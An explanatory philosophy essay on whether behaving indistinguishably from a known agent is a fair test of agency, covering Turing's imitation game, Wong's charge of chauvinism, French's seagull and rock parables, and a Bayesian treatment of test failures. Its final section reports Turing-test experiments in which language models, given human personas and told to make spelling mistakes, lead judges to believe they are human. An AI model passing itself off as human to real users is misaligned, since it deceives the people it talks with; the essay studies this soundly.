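# Behaving like a known agent as a test of agency, and the charge that the test is biased

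## The proposal that whatever behaves like an agent is one

An agent is a system that can act, rather than one that things merely happen to. Almost everyone agrees that healthy adult humans are agents and volcanoes are not. A chatbot and a swimming bacterium are harder cases. The chatbot answers questions, drafts letters and writes code using a large language model, which produces text by predicting one fragment after another. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims fairly straight, tumbles, and sets off again in a new direction. It tumbles less often while the food around it is getting richer, so over time it drifts toward more food. People describe both as doing things, but that doesn't show that either is an agent, since people also say that volcanoes destroy villages.

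Specialists disagree about whether bacteria and chatbots are agents. *Natural Agency* (Fulda, 2017) argues that bacteria are agents of a modest sort, too adaptive to be mere automata but lacking a thinker's open-ended responsiveness to rational norms. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) reports on a May 2026 symposium where the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi said that large language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions and are not agents in any meaningful sense. Another speaker, the ethicist Dominic Martin, thought the threshold for agency might be lower than people tend to assume.

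One way to decide whether something is an agent is to compare its behaviour with that of something everybody accepts as an agent. If observers cannot tell the two apart, the candidate counts as an agent too. The philosopher Hong Yu Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, finds this idea in Alan Turing's test for thinking machines, but objects that this kind of comparison is biased against any agent that behaves unlike the accepted ones.

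### What the words mean

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry starts from a very general definition, on which an agent is a being with the capacity to act and agency is the exercise of that capacity. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2026) describes agency as the capacity itself. This second definition is more useful for asking whether something can act at all, since a person in dreamless sleep still has the capacity.

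People disagree about how much the capacity to act requires. In the loosest sense, anything that causes a change acts, so acid acts on metal and agents are everywhere. In the sense that has dominated recent philosophy, to act is to do something intentionally, or at least something that derives from an intentional act. The standard theory adds that beliefs, desires and intentions must cause the movement in the right way. That fits a person who crosses the road to buy bread but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges, looks far too demanding for a bacterium. The difficulty goes away if the theory is read as an account of one important kind of agency that leaves room for simpler kinds.

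Chai and Railton, a computer scientist and a philosopher, treat agency as a profile with several dimensions. They list seven capacities: to represent the surroundings, to have goals, to attach expected values to possible behaviours, to choose among them, to plan, to learn from outcomes that differ from expectation, and to do all this more or less without outside control. A sponge larva has only a precursor of a nervous system and cannot plan, but it swims toward light, dodges threats and finds a spot on the reef to anchor itself. A robot vacuum cleaner can learn the map of a room and switch itself on when dust builds up. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny either of them some claim to being an agent. They do deny it to a grain of sand that a current tosses about, though its pattern of movement may be similar to that of either one.

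Agency is easily confused with intelligence, consciousness and moral status. Intelligence is flexible skill at solving problems, and the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran suggested at the 2026 symposium that present AI systems have it without being agents. Consciousness is subjective experience, and Tegan Maharaj, who works on AI safety, argued there that the kinds of agency that matter for governing AI do not require it. A being has moral status if its interests should count for their own sake, and the ethicist Jeff Sebo tied this status more closely to beliefs, desires and rational reflection than to the minimal agency of a simple organism.

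A paradigm agent is a system that everyone in the debate agrees is an agent, usually a healthy adult human. The reference agent is the paradigm agent, or kind of agent, whose behaviour the candidate has to match in a particular test.

### Two problems, and two ways of approaching them

Philosophers of action have mostly worked on the problem of how to distinguish behaviour that a system performs from behaviour that merely happens to it. They call this the problem of action. In Wong's example, someone may raise a hand in greeting, or the hand may rise because a magnetic pulse has stimulated the brain. Similarly, someone may kick deliberately, or their leg may kick because a doctor has tapped the tendon below the knee. The contrast also applies to thinking. A person may reason through a problem to reach the answer, or the answer may occur to them while they are daydreaming.

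All these examples assume there is somebody who can act. Wong treats whether a system can act at all as a separate question, which he calls the problem of agenthood. If the system cannot act, none of its behaviour is action, and there is no point in sorting that behaviour into actions and mere happenings. The problem of agenthood therefore comes first, and philosophers could skip it for adult humans only because they considered it settled. It becomes pressing with infants and animals. Wong observes that people are less comfortable ascribing agency to animals the more distantly related to us they are. The problem is more pressing still with artificial systems. The standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, defines the field as the study of agents that receive percepts and perform actions, and so assumes from the start what Wong wants shown.

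The two problems are harder to put in order than this suggests. Wong concedes that nobody can judge whether a system is an agent without some idea of which parts of its core repertoire would count as its actions. He also notes that observers often feel surer about whether a system is an agent than about whether any one of its movements is an action, since an action and a mere happening can look the same from the outside. The contrast between acting and undergoing also applies beyond humans. The lecture notes *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders* reproduce a passage in which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt maintains that a spider too can be active or passive with respect to the movements of its body, and that the contrast is the same in the spider as in us.

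Wong distinguishes two broad approaches to finding out whether an unfamiliar system is an agent. In the architectural approach, the investigator picks some systems that are undoubtedly agents, works out their internal organisation, and generalises from it. Quite different theories share this method. Some philosophers hold that an agent must have the faculty of reason. Tyler Burge looks for behaviour that comes from the central capacities of the whole organism, a condition that some single-celled creatures meet. Others require a living or life-like system that keeps itself going and whose goals arise from that effort.

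On the behavioural approach, the investigator is like a field biologist who meets a new species and cannot open it up, but can observe it and perhaps interact with it. Wong has this investigator ask whether the system behaves as though it were acting, which involves comparing it with a known agent. The investigator also asks whether making sense of the system requires what Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Wong ultimately wants both behavioural and architectural evidence, but his charge of bias concerns the comparison with known agents.

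### Turing's game

That comparison is modeled on the imitation game, which Turing (1950) proposed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* to replace the question of whether machines can think. Turing considered that question too vague to answer and thought it absurd to settle it by surveying how people use the words "machine" and "think".

A man, a woman and an interrogator first play the game without a machine. The interrogator sits alone in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and has to question them to work out which is the man. The man tries to cause a wrong answer, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often as before. The test therefore measures the rate of error over many games, so fooling one gullible judge proves nothing. Later in the paper Turing gives the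 woman's part to a man, so that a machine competes against a human, and this version is what people now usually mean by the Turing test. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning.

The interrogator receives all the answers typed, ideally over a teleprinter, a typewriter that transmits by wire. In the opening game, typing keeps the man's tone of voice from giving him away. When a machine plays, typing serves the larger purpose of drawing what Turing called "a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities of a man". Turing saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial skin, even if a chemist could make it. He did not want to penalise the machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions, any more than he would penalise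 a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. Wong likewise reads the typed medium as a guard against prejudice in favour of whatever looks or sounds human.

Turing wanted the test to be fair, so he removed the differences he considered irrelevant to thought, but he kept every difference that shows up in the answers themselves. He assumed that the machine's best strategy would be to give the answers a man would naturally give, and one of his sample exchanges suggests that this might include imitating a man's slowness and mistakes. Asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, the respondent pauses for about thirty seconds and answers 105,621, which is a hundred too low. A quick, correct reply might well have given a machine away. Turing considered the objection that a machine might think very differently from a man and called it a very strong one, but he held that it need not trouble anybody if some machine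 does play the game well.

### From thinking to acting

Turing proposed a test for thought and made no claim about agency. Wong connects the two by arguing that thinking is itself a form of agency, so a system that can think can ordinarily act. If passing Turing's test shows that a system can think, it also shows that the system is an agent. The Turing test is then one example of an indistinguishability test for agency, which a candidate passes when observers cannot tell its behaviour from the reference agent's.

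Some philosophers doubt that thinking is a form of agency. On the standard theory, thinking a particular thought would be an intentional action only if one already intended to think it, which would mean having it in mind beforehand. Considerations like this led the philosopher Galen Strawson to doubt that thoughts are often actions. Alfred Mele's reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out for decisions, is that the intention can be more general. Someone who is making up her mind intends to settle the question before her, and that is enough to make her deciding an action, even though she did not intend in advance to decide as she did. A similar answer seems available for conversation, since a person can intend to answer the interrogator without having intended each sentence.

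Wong needs to claim only that some thinking is action, and he grants that a wandering mind is not acting. Mele's reply establishes that claim for a human player, but it establishes less for a machine, because whether a chatbot intends to settle or answer anything is part of the dispute. For a machine, the inference relies on Turing's original proposal that conversation of this quality is good evidence of thought.

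### Conversation and movement

Wong remarks that a system certainly does not need to match a human in conversation to be an agent. The bacterium, for example, could not hold a typed conversation. He therefore suggests a series of tests, each with its own domain of behaviour and its own reference agent. Conversation would be one domain and movement another. Movement divides further into many classes, including the taxes of single-celled organisms, which are directed movements toward or away from a stimulus.

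A test of that last kind could at least include a bacterium, but somebody would have to choose the reference agent. The undisputed agents are mostly humans, who do not move by runs and tumbles as bacteria do. If the reference were a second bacterium, the test would show only that one disputed case resembles another.

The two domains are much older than Turing. In part V of the *Discourse on the method* (1637), Descartes maintained that if machines had the organs and outward form of an ape or some other animal without reason, we would have no means of knowing that they differed in nature from the animals themselves. But he thought two tests would expose machines in human form, however well they imitated us. The first is flexible speech. A machine might utter words, and might even cry out that it was hurt when somebody touched it in a certain place, but it could not arrange words in varied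 ways to reply fittingly to whatever people said in its presence. The second is breadth of action. A machine might do many things as well as any of us or better, but it would fail at others, because each of its organs needs a special arrangement for each particular action, whereas reason is "an universal instrument that is alike available on every occasion".

Writers sometimes treat this passage as a forerunner of Turing's proposal, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* entry notes. The resemblance is close on speech, because Descartes also disregarded the voice. He counted the signs invented by people born deaf and mute as real language, but not the words of magpies and parrots. His second mark is wider than movement in Wong's sense, since it covers conduct in "all the occurrences of life", but it also concerns what a body can be seen to do. Descartes had a different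 aim, however. He was looking for reason, and he used the tests mainly to show who lacked it. He applied both to animals and concluded that they have no reason at all. He did not count some animals' superior skill at particular tasks as evidence of reason, because a clock also keeps time better than we do.

### The charge of bias

Wong widens Turing's test into a series, then asks why indistinguishability from some paradigm agent should be the criterion for being an agent *simpliciter*, that is, an agent of any kind. He writes that privileging this criterion is "a methodological bias that would count against possible agents" whose behaviour is rather different from that of the recognised ones. Later in the essay he calls the same fault a kind of chauvinism, which in this debate means wrongly denying agency to systems because they differ from familiar cases. He also charges the architectural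 approach with chauvinism for its attachment to reason, language and central nervous systems.

Wong's main worry about judging by behaviour is over-attribution rather than chauvinism. People tend to ascribe agency to systems that lack it, even when they watch simple geometric figures move on a screen. A comparison with known agents could in principle lead to both mistakes, accepting a clever imitation and rejecting a strange but genuine agent. The charge of bias concerns only the second. Wong states it in a couple of sentences, mostly as questions, and names no particular agent that such a test has wrongly failed.

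The habit he complains of is common in the philosophy of action. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, observes that philosophers who wanted to explain the difference between activity and passivity have tended to take human intentional action as their paradigm case, which makes it difficult to give positive accounts of more elementary forms of agency. Comparing a bacterium with a person who acts for reasons easily shows what the bacterium lacks, but describing what it has, if it is an agent, requires a different starting point. Facal reports that participants at the 2026 symposium raised much the same difficulty when they questioned whether human agency should be the benchmark for anything else, and that several of them wanted to examine other forms of agency on their own terms.

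## Whether the test can be biased if failing it proves nothing

A test for agency is unfair to a candidate only if someone draws a conclusion from the candidate's failure, and on one reading of Turing, no one should. He imagined the imitation game reversed, with a man pretending to be a machine, and thought the man would do very badly because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once. No one would infer that the man could not think. A machine that thinks very differently from a man might lose the original game in the same way, but Turing held that this need not trouble us if some machine does play well.

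That answer works for a machine that passes, since other kinds of thinking may exist without giving us any reason to doubt this machine's. It doesn't settle what to conclude about a machine that fails. A defender of the test can reply that passing is enough to establish agency, while failing is no evidence either way. Under that rule, the bias Wong alleges would harm no agent, because a strange agent that fails is no worse off than it was before the test.

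Turing never stated this rule, and he seems to have wanted more from his test than it provides. When he limited the game to digital computers, he remarked that the restriction, like his criterion for thinking, would be unsatisfactory only if digital computers turned out to be unable to play well. He expected them to play well, but the remark suggests that he saw little use in a criterion that nothing meets, even if it never misjudges anything.

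### Seagulls and rocks

French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, agreed with Turing that any machine able to pass the Turing test would have to be intelligent. But he used a parable to argue that the test is nearly useless for finding out about intelligence in general.

The people of a Nordic island know only one kind of flying animal, the seagull. Their two philosophers try to define flying. It can't just be moving through the air, because a pebble tossed into the sea does that. It can't be staying aloft for a long time, because clouds, smoke and children's balloons do that. Having wings and feathers isn't enough either, because penguins have both. The philosophers give up on a definition and rely on their certainty that the island's seagulls fly. They also agree that flight has something to do with being airborne, and that feathers, beaks and hollow bones are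 probably superficial.

Turing's article gives the two philosophers the idea of setting up two three-dimensional radar screens. One tracks a real seagull and the other tracks a machine whose inventor claims that it flies. The philosophers may run any experiment they like, but they may watch only the screens, which hide beaks and feathers much as Turing's teleprinter hid skin and voice. The machine passes if neither philosopher can ever tell which trace is the seagull's. Someone might object that the ability to dip in flight, say, has nothing to do with flying. The philosophers reply that they want a sufficient condition and do not mind if the test requires more than flight does. An inventor whose machine fails has nothing to complain of, because they conclude only that "maybe it can, maybe it can't" fly.

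Helicopters, jet aeroplanes, bats, beetles, albatrosses and hummingbirds all fail this test. French suspects that only seagulls would pass, and perhaps only seagulls from that island. He concludes that the philosophers have a test for flight as Nordic seagulls practise it, and that Turing's game is likewise a test for intelligence as humans practise it.

French also remarks that the Seagull Test rightly rules out bullets, soap bubbles and snowballs. But the philosophers can't consistently say that if they also hold that failing the test proves nothing. A bullet and a helicopter both fail, and if failing proves nothing about the helicopter, it proves nothing about the bullet. With this disclaimer, the test avoids wrongly ruling out unusual fliers only because it rules out nothing, not even things that plainly do not fly.

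Ten years later, *Peeking behind the screen* (French, 2000) added a parable about a committee of sports professors who want to define strength. The committee certifies as strong anyone who can pick up a 5,000-pound rock with bare hands, and adds that a person who fails this Rock Test may still be strong. Critics worry that somebody might lift the rock by a trick, so the committee raises the weight to 25 tonnes, and now everyone agrees that whoever passes must be strong. But no human being could lift even the lighter rock, so the test, though it never gives a wrong answer, is useless because nobody passes it.

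French thought the Turing test was much like the Rock Test, because questions that draw on a lifetime of human experience would expose anything that had not lived a human life. That now looks too strong for chatbots, at least in short conversations, where they often pass for human. But chatbots have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and the comparison still seems fair for an agent without such training.

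The committee added weight to avoid certifying people who were not strong, and as a result certified nobody. Block (1978) named these two kinds of mistake for theories of mind in *Troubles with Functionalism*. Liberalism is ascribing mental properties to things that lack them, and chauvinism is denying them to things that have them. In Block's example of chauvinism, a theory that builds in the details of human psychology would deny that Martians whose psychology works quite differently from ours have minds at all.

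In Wong's terms, liberalism about agency means over-attributing it. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (Gardner and Baulin, 2025) points out that this is easy to do: attempts at a broad formal definition of an agent tend to include thermostats and perhaps even soap bubbles. A demanding comparison with humans excludes both, but whether it is also chauvinist depends on what the investigator says about everything else it excludes.

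### From flight to agency

French's parables are persuasive because readers already know that helicopters fly and that many people who cannot lift 25 tonnes are strong. Nobody has such independent knowledge about disputed cases of agency. If a bacterium fails a comparison with humans, someone who thinks bacteria are agents will liken it to the helicopter, and someone who thinks they are not will liken it to the bullet. The analogy therefore shows that a test of this kind could miss genuine agents, but showing that it does miss some requires an agent that everyone accepts and that fails the test. For typed conversation, a dog would be such an example, at least for those who have given up the older view that action requires language, which Wong says has drawn serious criticism.

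The other half of the defence, that passing is enough, is less secure for agency than for flight. Flying is largely a matter of how a thing moves through the air, so a machine whose path matches a seagull's has a very good claim to be flying. Acting also depends on what produces the movement. A deliberate kick and a knee jerk can trace the same path, and a puppet could in principle match a dancer step for step even though the only agent was the person holding the strings. Saying that failure proves nothing doesn't solve this problem, because it applies only to candidates that fail.

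French also objected that the Turing test gives a single result, whereas intelligence comes in degrees, with spiders having a little, sparrows more, and dogs and monkeys more still. This objection applies fairly well to the agency test. If agency is a profile of several capacities, as Chai and Railton think, then a sponge larva that has some of them gets the same result as a grain of sand that has none. A defender can answer that the test was only meant to settle whether something is an agent at all. But the larva's result doesn't settle that, and an investigator who wants to know what the larva can do needs a different method. French similarly suggested that the field needed a theory of intelligence more than a test for it.

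### Sufficient condition, definition or evidence

Whether the charge of bias applies depends on how people use the result. Someone who uses the test only as a sufficient condition for agency concludes nothing when a system fails it, so they never wrongly deny that a system is an agent. If chauvinism means wrongly denying agency, the charge does not apply to them.

A weaker complaint still holds if investigators rely on this test alone. All the agents they certify will behave like humans, so anyone who studies those agents to learn what agency is like will find human-like behaviour everywhere, because the test selected for it. Lyon and Keijzer make a comparable point about the study of cognition in *The Human Stain*. Biologists use stains to colour particular structures in a sample, which makes those structures easy to see and leaves others faint. Bacteriologists once thought the Gram stain,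 which only some bacteria retain, marked a major natural division. The difference turned out to lie in the structure of the cell wall, and the two groups exchange genes and coordinate their behaviour with each other. Lyon and Keijzer think that using humans as the guide to cognition has had a similar effect, making a few features look diagnostic while researchers neglected the basic behaviour of simpler creatures.

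The strict use is also hard to maintain in practice. If an institution grants some status only to systems that have passed, it treats an agent that failed the same way it treats a rock, even if it officially considers it an open question whether the system that failed is an agent.

Someone might instead use the test as a definition, so that being an agent just means behaving indistinguishably from the reference agent. Wong's charge then applies in full, because a system that fails is not an agent, whatever else is true of it. Wong seems to have this view in mind when he returns to the charge later in his essay and asks, "who is to say that only systems which behave like them can be agentive?" The word "only" makes such behavior necessary for agency, but if the test is only a sufficient condition, a system that fails it could still be an agent.

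It is unclear whether anyone holds the definitional view. Turing's worry about machines that think differently from a man makes sense only if there could be thinking that the game fails to detect, even though his decision to replace the question about thinking with the game may sound like a definition. Definitional approaches are familiar from neighbouring debates. *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary*, a 2025 paper on cognition in very simple organisms, describes a "definition-first approach" in which philosophers introduce a necessary or sufficient condition for cognition and then use it to decide which organisms qualify. But those conditions, such as having states that represent things, do not usually mention resemblance to a particular creature.

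Most people, I suspect, would be tempted to use the test as evidence.

When the test is used this way, a pass makes agency more probable and a failure makes it less probable, but neither settles the matter. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) recommend a similar approach to the mental capacities of language models. They hold that both successes and failures are only defeasible evidence, which further findings can overturn.

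Wong himself treats failure as evidence when he discusses ChatGPT. He observes that in the agents we know, broad abilities depend on narrower ones and occur alongside them. ChatGPT did poorly on visual reasoning puzzles such as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, which gave him a reason to doubt that its fluent conversation came from an agent. Later models have done much better on the first version of those puzzles, but this doesn't change how he reasoned. He expected an unfamiliar candidate to fit a pattern found in familiar agents, which comes close to the habit he criticises.

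### What a failure does to the probability

Some invented figures can show where the bias lies. Suppose an investigator assigns a prior probability of 0.5 to a certain system being an agent. Suppose also that a system that is not an agent passes the test 2 per cent of the time, perhaps because it is a clever imitation. An agent passes 70 per cent of the time if it behaves like a human, and 1 per cent of the time if it behaves quite unlike one.

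The system fails. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, tells her to take the probability that the system is an agent and fails, and divide it by the total probability that it fails. If she assumes that any agent would be human-like, then agents fail 30 per cent of the time and non-agents 98 per cent of the time, which gives

(0.5 × 0.30) / (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.98) = 0.15 / 0.64 ≈ 0.23.

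If she assumes instead that an agent of this sort would be unlike humans, agents fail 99 per cent of the time, and the result is

(0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.98) = 0.495 / 0.985 ≈ 0.50.

The system behaves the same way in both calculations, which differ only in the pass rate she assumed for agents. She loses more than half her confidence in its agency in one and none in the other.

| Her assumption about agents | Probability of agency after a failure | Probability of agency after a pass |
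|---|---|---|
| All human-like | 0.23 | 0.97 |
| Half of each kind | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| All unlike humans | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The 0.33 makes sense if real agents of this sort pass even less often than imitations do, because a convincingly human performance is then a sign of imitation and should count against agency.

The middle row probably describes a careful investigator, who does not know which kind of agent she might be dealing with. She starts with a probability of 0.25 that the system is a human-like agent and 0.25 that it is an agent unlike humans. After the system fails the test, the first probability drops to about 0.09 and the second rises to about 0.30. She should therefore become more confident that the system is an agent unlike humans, but less confident that it is an agent at all.

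So the test need not be biased when people use it as evidence, but its users can easily be. To estimate how often agents pass, somebody has to try the test on a sample of agents, and the only available sample consists of systems that people already recognise as agents. The 70 per cent comes from that sample. Nobody can measure the 1 per cent in the same way, because the investigator would first have to know which of the strange candidates are agents, which is what she was using the test to find out.

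A failure leaves the probability of agency unchanged only if agents and non-agents fail equally often. In that case they also pass equally often, and a pass is no evidence either. So if a pass counts in favour of agency, a failure must count against it to some extent. Someone who says that failing proves nothing can reply that lowering a probability falls short of proof, which is true, or that the drop is very small. The drop is small when hardly any agents pass. If one agent in a hundred passes and no non-agent ever does, a pass establishes agency, but a failure lowers the probability only from 0.5 to about 0.497. The Rock Test is roughly like this, and an investigator who used such a test on many agents would almost always end up with nearly the same probability she started with.

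### Why a genuine agent might fail

An agent can fail the test for reasons that have little to do with its agency. Millière and Rathkopf distinguish performance, how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, from competence, its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Psychologists apply this distinction to people in both directions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, and an anxious student who knows the material may perform badly. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers explain away language models' successes much more readily than their failures.

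They use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the tendency to read every failure as incompetence. Auxiliary factors affect performance but are not part of the ability being tested. For instance, an animal may fail the mirror test for self-recognition because it has no interest in removing the mark the experimenter put on its body. In one of their examples from language models, Lakretz and colleagues found that people outperformed models at making verbs agree with distant subjects in sentences with nested clauses. But only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen gave models a prompt with a few examples, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

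Some auxiliary factors are internal. One experimental model had to complete a sentence about someone putting glow sticks into jars who needed larger jars because something was too big. After a few rounds of internal computation, its top answer was "jars", which is wrong, but after more rounds it changed to "glow sticks". In small networks trained on a form of addition, memorised answers can keep interfering with a general method the network has already learned.

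Similar factors could easily spoil a test for agency. A candidate may have no interest in the interrogator's questions, or may act too slowly to show its agency in a five-minute conversation. An investigator who notices such factors can try to correct for them, as Lampinen did by giving the candidate better conditions.

Correction has a limit, though, because an indistinguishability test measures resemblance. A machine can succeed at arithmetic in its own way, and even do better than we do, because the standard of success does not depend on how people behave. In the imitation game, even quick and correct arithmetic can count against it. Better conditions help an agent that would behave like a human if given the chance, but an agent whose natural behaviour is unlike a human's will fail even under ideal conditions.

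Millière and Rathkopf call the other bias in their taxonomy mechanistic chauvinism, the habit of dismissing a model's success because it used a different process from ours. They argue that a network that has learned a general method of addition is competent at addition even if people use another method, whereas a system that stores a long list of sums is not. Turing-type tests avoid this bias completely because the interrogator never sees the process. This gives them an advantage over the architectural approach but also a familiar weakness, since the interrogator cannot see a stored list of replies either.

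### Adding more reference agents

Wong suggests a series of tests with different reference agents in different domains, which looks like a remedy. A candidate that cannot converse might still move like some recognised agent, and would then count as an agent.

A series of tests reduces the number of agents that an investigator misjudges, but the mistake is just as serious for agents that resemble none of the reference agents. Suppose there are three tests with three different reference agents, and the investigator assumes that any agent resembles one of the three. Such an agent passes the test that suits it 70 per cent of the time and each of the others 1 per cent of the time. If the results are independent, it fails all three about 29 per cent of the time, while a non-agent does so about 94 per cent of the time. After three failures, she puts the probability of agency at 0.24, almost the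 same as after one failure before. An investigator who expected any agent to resemble none of the three, and to pass each test 1 per cent of the time, would have stayed at about 0.51.

The more liberal standard also produces more false positives, because a non-agent now has three chances to pass and passes at least one test about 6 per cent of the time. A pass somewhere in the series therefore raises the probability of agency to 0.92, compared with 0.97 for a pass on the single test.

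The deeper difficulty is that the investigator has to choose the reference agents, and can choose only systems that people already recognise as agents. Extending the series step by step, by letting whatever passes a comparison with humans become a reference agent for the next comparison, does little to solve this. Each step requires indistinguishability, so a new agent can differ very little from the last. If the investigator requires only similarity, the chain can extend to any kind of system. Chai and Railton's drifting grain of sand moves in a pattern similar to a sponge larva's, and a long enough chain of similar movers would make the grain an agent as well.

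### Starting from humans and stopping there

A better reply for defenders of the comparison is that every inquiry has to start from clear cases. Lyon and Keijzer set out this argument fairly, though they prefer a different approach. Human beings are the one example of cognition that everybody accepts. Words such as "perception" and "memory" exist because people needed them to make sense of their own experience, and it is hard to see how anyone could have identified either in another species except through an apparent likeness to the human kind. The argument doesn't imply that humans are typical, and a finished theory might well show that they are unusual.

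Lyon (2006), in *The biogenic approach to cognition*, contrasts an anthropogenic approach, which takes human cognition as the paradigm and works down to a more general concept, with a biogenic approach, which starts from the facts of biology and works up to the human case. She argues that the biogenic approach is better for a general theory of cognition because biological facts constrain it more tightly. She and Keijzer add that the two approaches ideally complement each other. They call the choice between them a "methodological bias", a phrase Wong later used as a criticism, but they mean only a strategic bet on where to begin.

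Such a bet is harmless as long as the investigator can still change her mind. Millière and Rathkopf consider the objection that human cognition is the only proper standard for language models, since humans are the only undisputed examples of thinking with language and the models learn from human data. They accept that research must presumably begin with a comparison to humans. But they follow the philosopher Ali Boyle in holding that human abilities should serve as an initial search template, not as a necessary condition. On their account, investigators look for something like a human ability, find out what the system is doing, revise their idea of the ability, and look again. After enough rounds, the categories may differ greatly from the human ones.

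Lyon and Keijzer note that researchers who start from humans often go on judging whether an animal is cognitive by how closely its abilities resemble ours. Starting from biology carries a similar risk, because a machine that failed for being unlike a human would do no better if the standard were a living cell. Lyon and Keijzer consider it irrelevant whether a machine could mimic or possess the processes they study, whereas Wong's whole question is about the agency of machines. Gardner and Baulin criticise the human-centred assumptions in the concept of an agent, yet they reserve the word "agential" for fully autonomous systems that produce and maintain themselves, a class that at present arguably contains only living organisms.

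An indistinguishability test makes revision particularly difficult. The investigator picks the reference agent before the test begins, and nothing the candidate does can change that choice, because any unexpected behaviour just helps the observers tell the two apart. In French's parable, a hummingbird that hovered in front of the radar would immediately be distinguished from a seagull. If the philosophers had stopped asking whether it was a seagull, they could have learned from it that flight does not require gliding.

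## Experiments in conversation: machines that pass and people who fail

When researchers run Turing's game on language models, the reference agent is usually a volunteer typing at another keyboard. The interrogators do not know which partner is human, so the experiment measures how often people pass as well as how often machines do. People fail much more often than one might expect.

### The tests so far

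Researchers use two designs. In a two-party test, the interrogator exchanges messages with one "witness", which may be a human or a machine, and decides which it is. In a three-party test, which is closer to Turing's own, the interrogator questions a human and a machine side by side and has to decide which is the human.

*Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) reports an early two-party test, open to the public, that tried many different sets of instructions on OpenAI's model GPT-4. With the best set, GPT-4 passed for human in 49.7 per cent of games, compared with 66 per cent for real humans. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, adapted those instructions for a controlled experiment with 500 online participants and five-minute conversations. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time and real humans 67 per cent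 of the time. They judged ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules, to be human only 22 per cent of the time, so they were not just guessing.

Jones and Bergen count this as a pass because interrogators did no better than chance at identifying GPT-4. But interrogators judged the real humans to be human significantly more often than GPT-4, so GPT-4 did not quite pass if passing means matching the reference agent.

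A three-party test avoids this ambiguity. The machine wins if the interrogator judges it, rather than the person it plays against, to be the human, so a machine that wins half its games does exactly as well as the people. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran such a test with 126 psychology students and 158 paid online participants, who played 1,023 games. A typical game lasted a little over four minutes. With suitable instructions, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 won 73 per cent of its games and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B won 56 per cent, while ELIZA won 23 per cent.

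Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 participants and fixed 15-minute conversations. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then. Its successor, GPT-5, won 59 per cent of its games, LLaMa again won 56 per cent, and ELIZA dropped to 17 per cent. The extra time seems to have helped people a little against ELIZA, a simple program, but they still did no better than chance against the language models.

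All of these tests were in English. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish, because models have much less Finnish text to learn from and written Finnish differs a lot from spoken Finnish. Before the games, they predicted that Finnish judges would spot ChatGPT 5.2 more often than chance. In 36 games of 30 to 100 minutes, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. The model passed by the criterion the researchers had set, but the sample is so small that judges with a true accuracy of about 65 per cent might still have produced a result like this.

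### The same model with and without a persona

GPT-4.5 and LLaMa achieved their high scores only when Jones and Bergen told them what sort of person to be. The prompt described an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen tried five prompts on seven models and chose this persona because it did best. In other games, they gave the same models a minimal prompt, with instructions to take part in a Turing test and convince the interrogator that they were human. Both prompts also contained practical information, such as recent news and the rules the human players had read.

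With the minimal prompt, GPT-4.5 won 36 per cent of its games instead of 73, and LLaMa won 38 per cent instead of 56. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA.

Rathi, Bergen and Jones reported a similar difference in a two-party design in *Judging the Judges* (2025). Fifty students read transcripts of other students' conversations and judged whether each witness was human. OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared with several prompts. Readers took it for human 84 per cent of the time when it was prompted to write informally and make spelling mistakes, 64 per cent when prompted to be sarcastic and moody, and 30 per cent when prompted only to be persuasive.

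| Judges | Model | Judged human with a persona | Judged human with a minimal prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, three-party (Jones and Bergen) | GPT-4.5 | 69% | 28% |
| Paid participants, three-party (Jones and Bergen) | GPT-4.5 | 76% | 42% |
| Students, three-party (Jones and Bergen) | LLaMa-3.1-405B | 45% | 26% |
| Paid participants, three-party (Jones and Bergen) | LLaMa-3.1-405B | 65% | 47% |
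| Students reading transcripts (Rathi and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 84% (informal), 64% (sarcastic) | 30% |

Within each row, the underlying model is the same. A prompt adds text for the model to continue from without retraining it, so whatever the model could do with one prompt it could in some sense already do with the other. If changing the prompt changes the verdict from "machine" to "human", the verdict depends on something other than the model's underlying abilities.

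Jones and Bergen deny that this undermines GPT-4.5's pass. They argue that every AI system needs some instruction, and that a model with none would fail trivially by identifying itself as an AI. They add that developers could train a model to write the same way without a prompt, and that this would not change anyone's conclusion. Both points seem right if the question is whether a machine can imitate a person. GPT-4.5 can, but the minimal prompt did not elicit that ability.

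The reply works less well if a pass is supposed to show that the system can think or act. It would be strange if a description of a slangy introvert turned something that was not an agent into one. GPT-4.5 is presumably an agent both with and without the persona, or in neither case, so the test gave a wrong result either when the model failed without the persona or when it passed with it. Someone could argue that the model and its prompt together form a new system, but they would have to explain why this prompt creates an agent and the minimal one does not.

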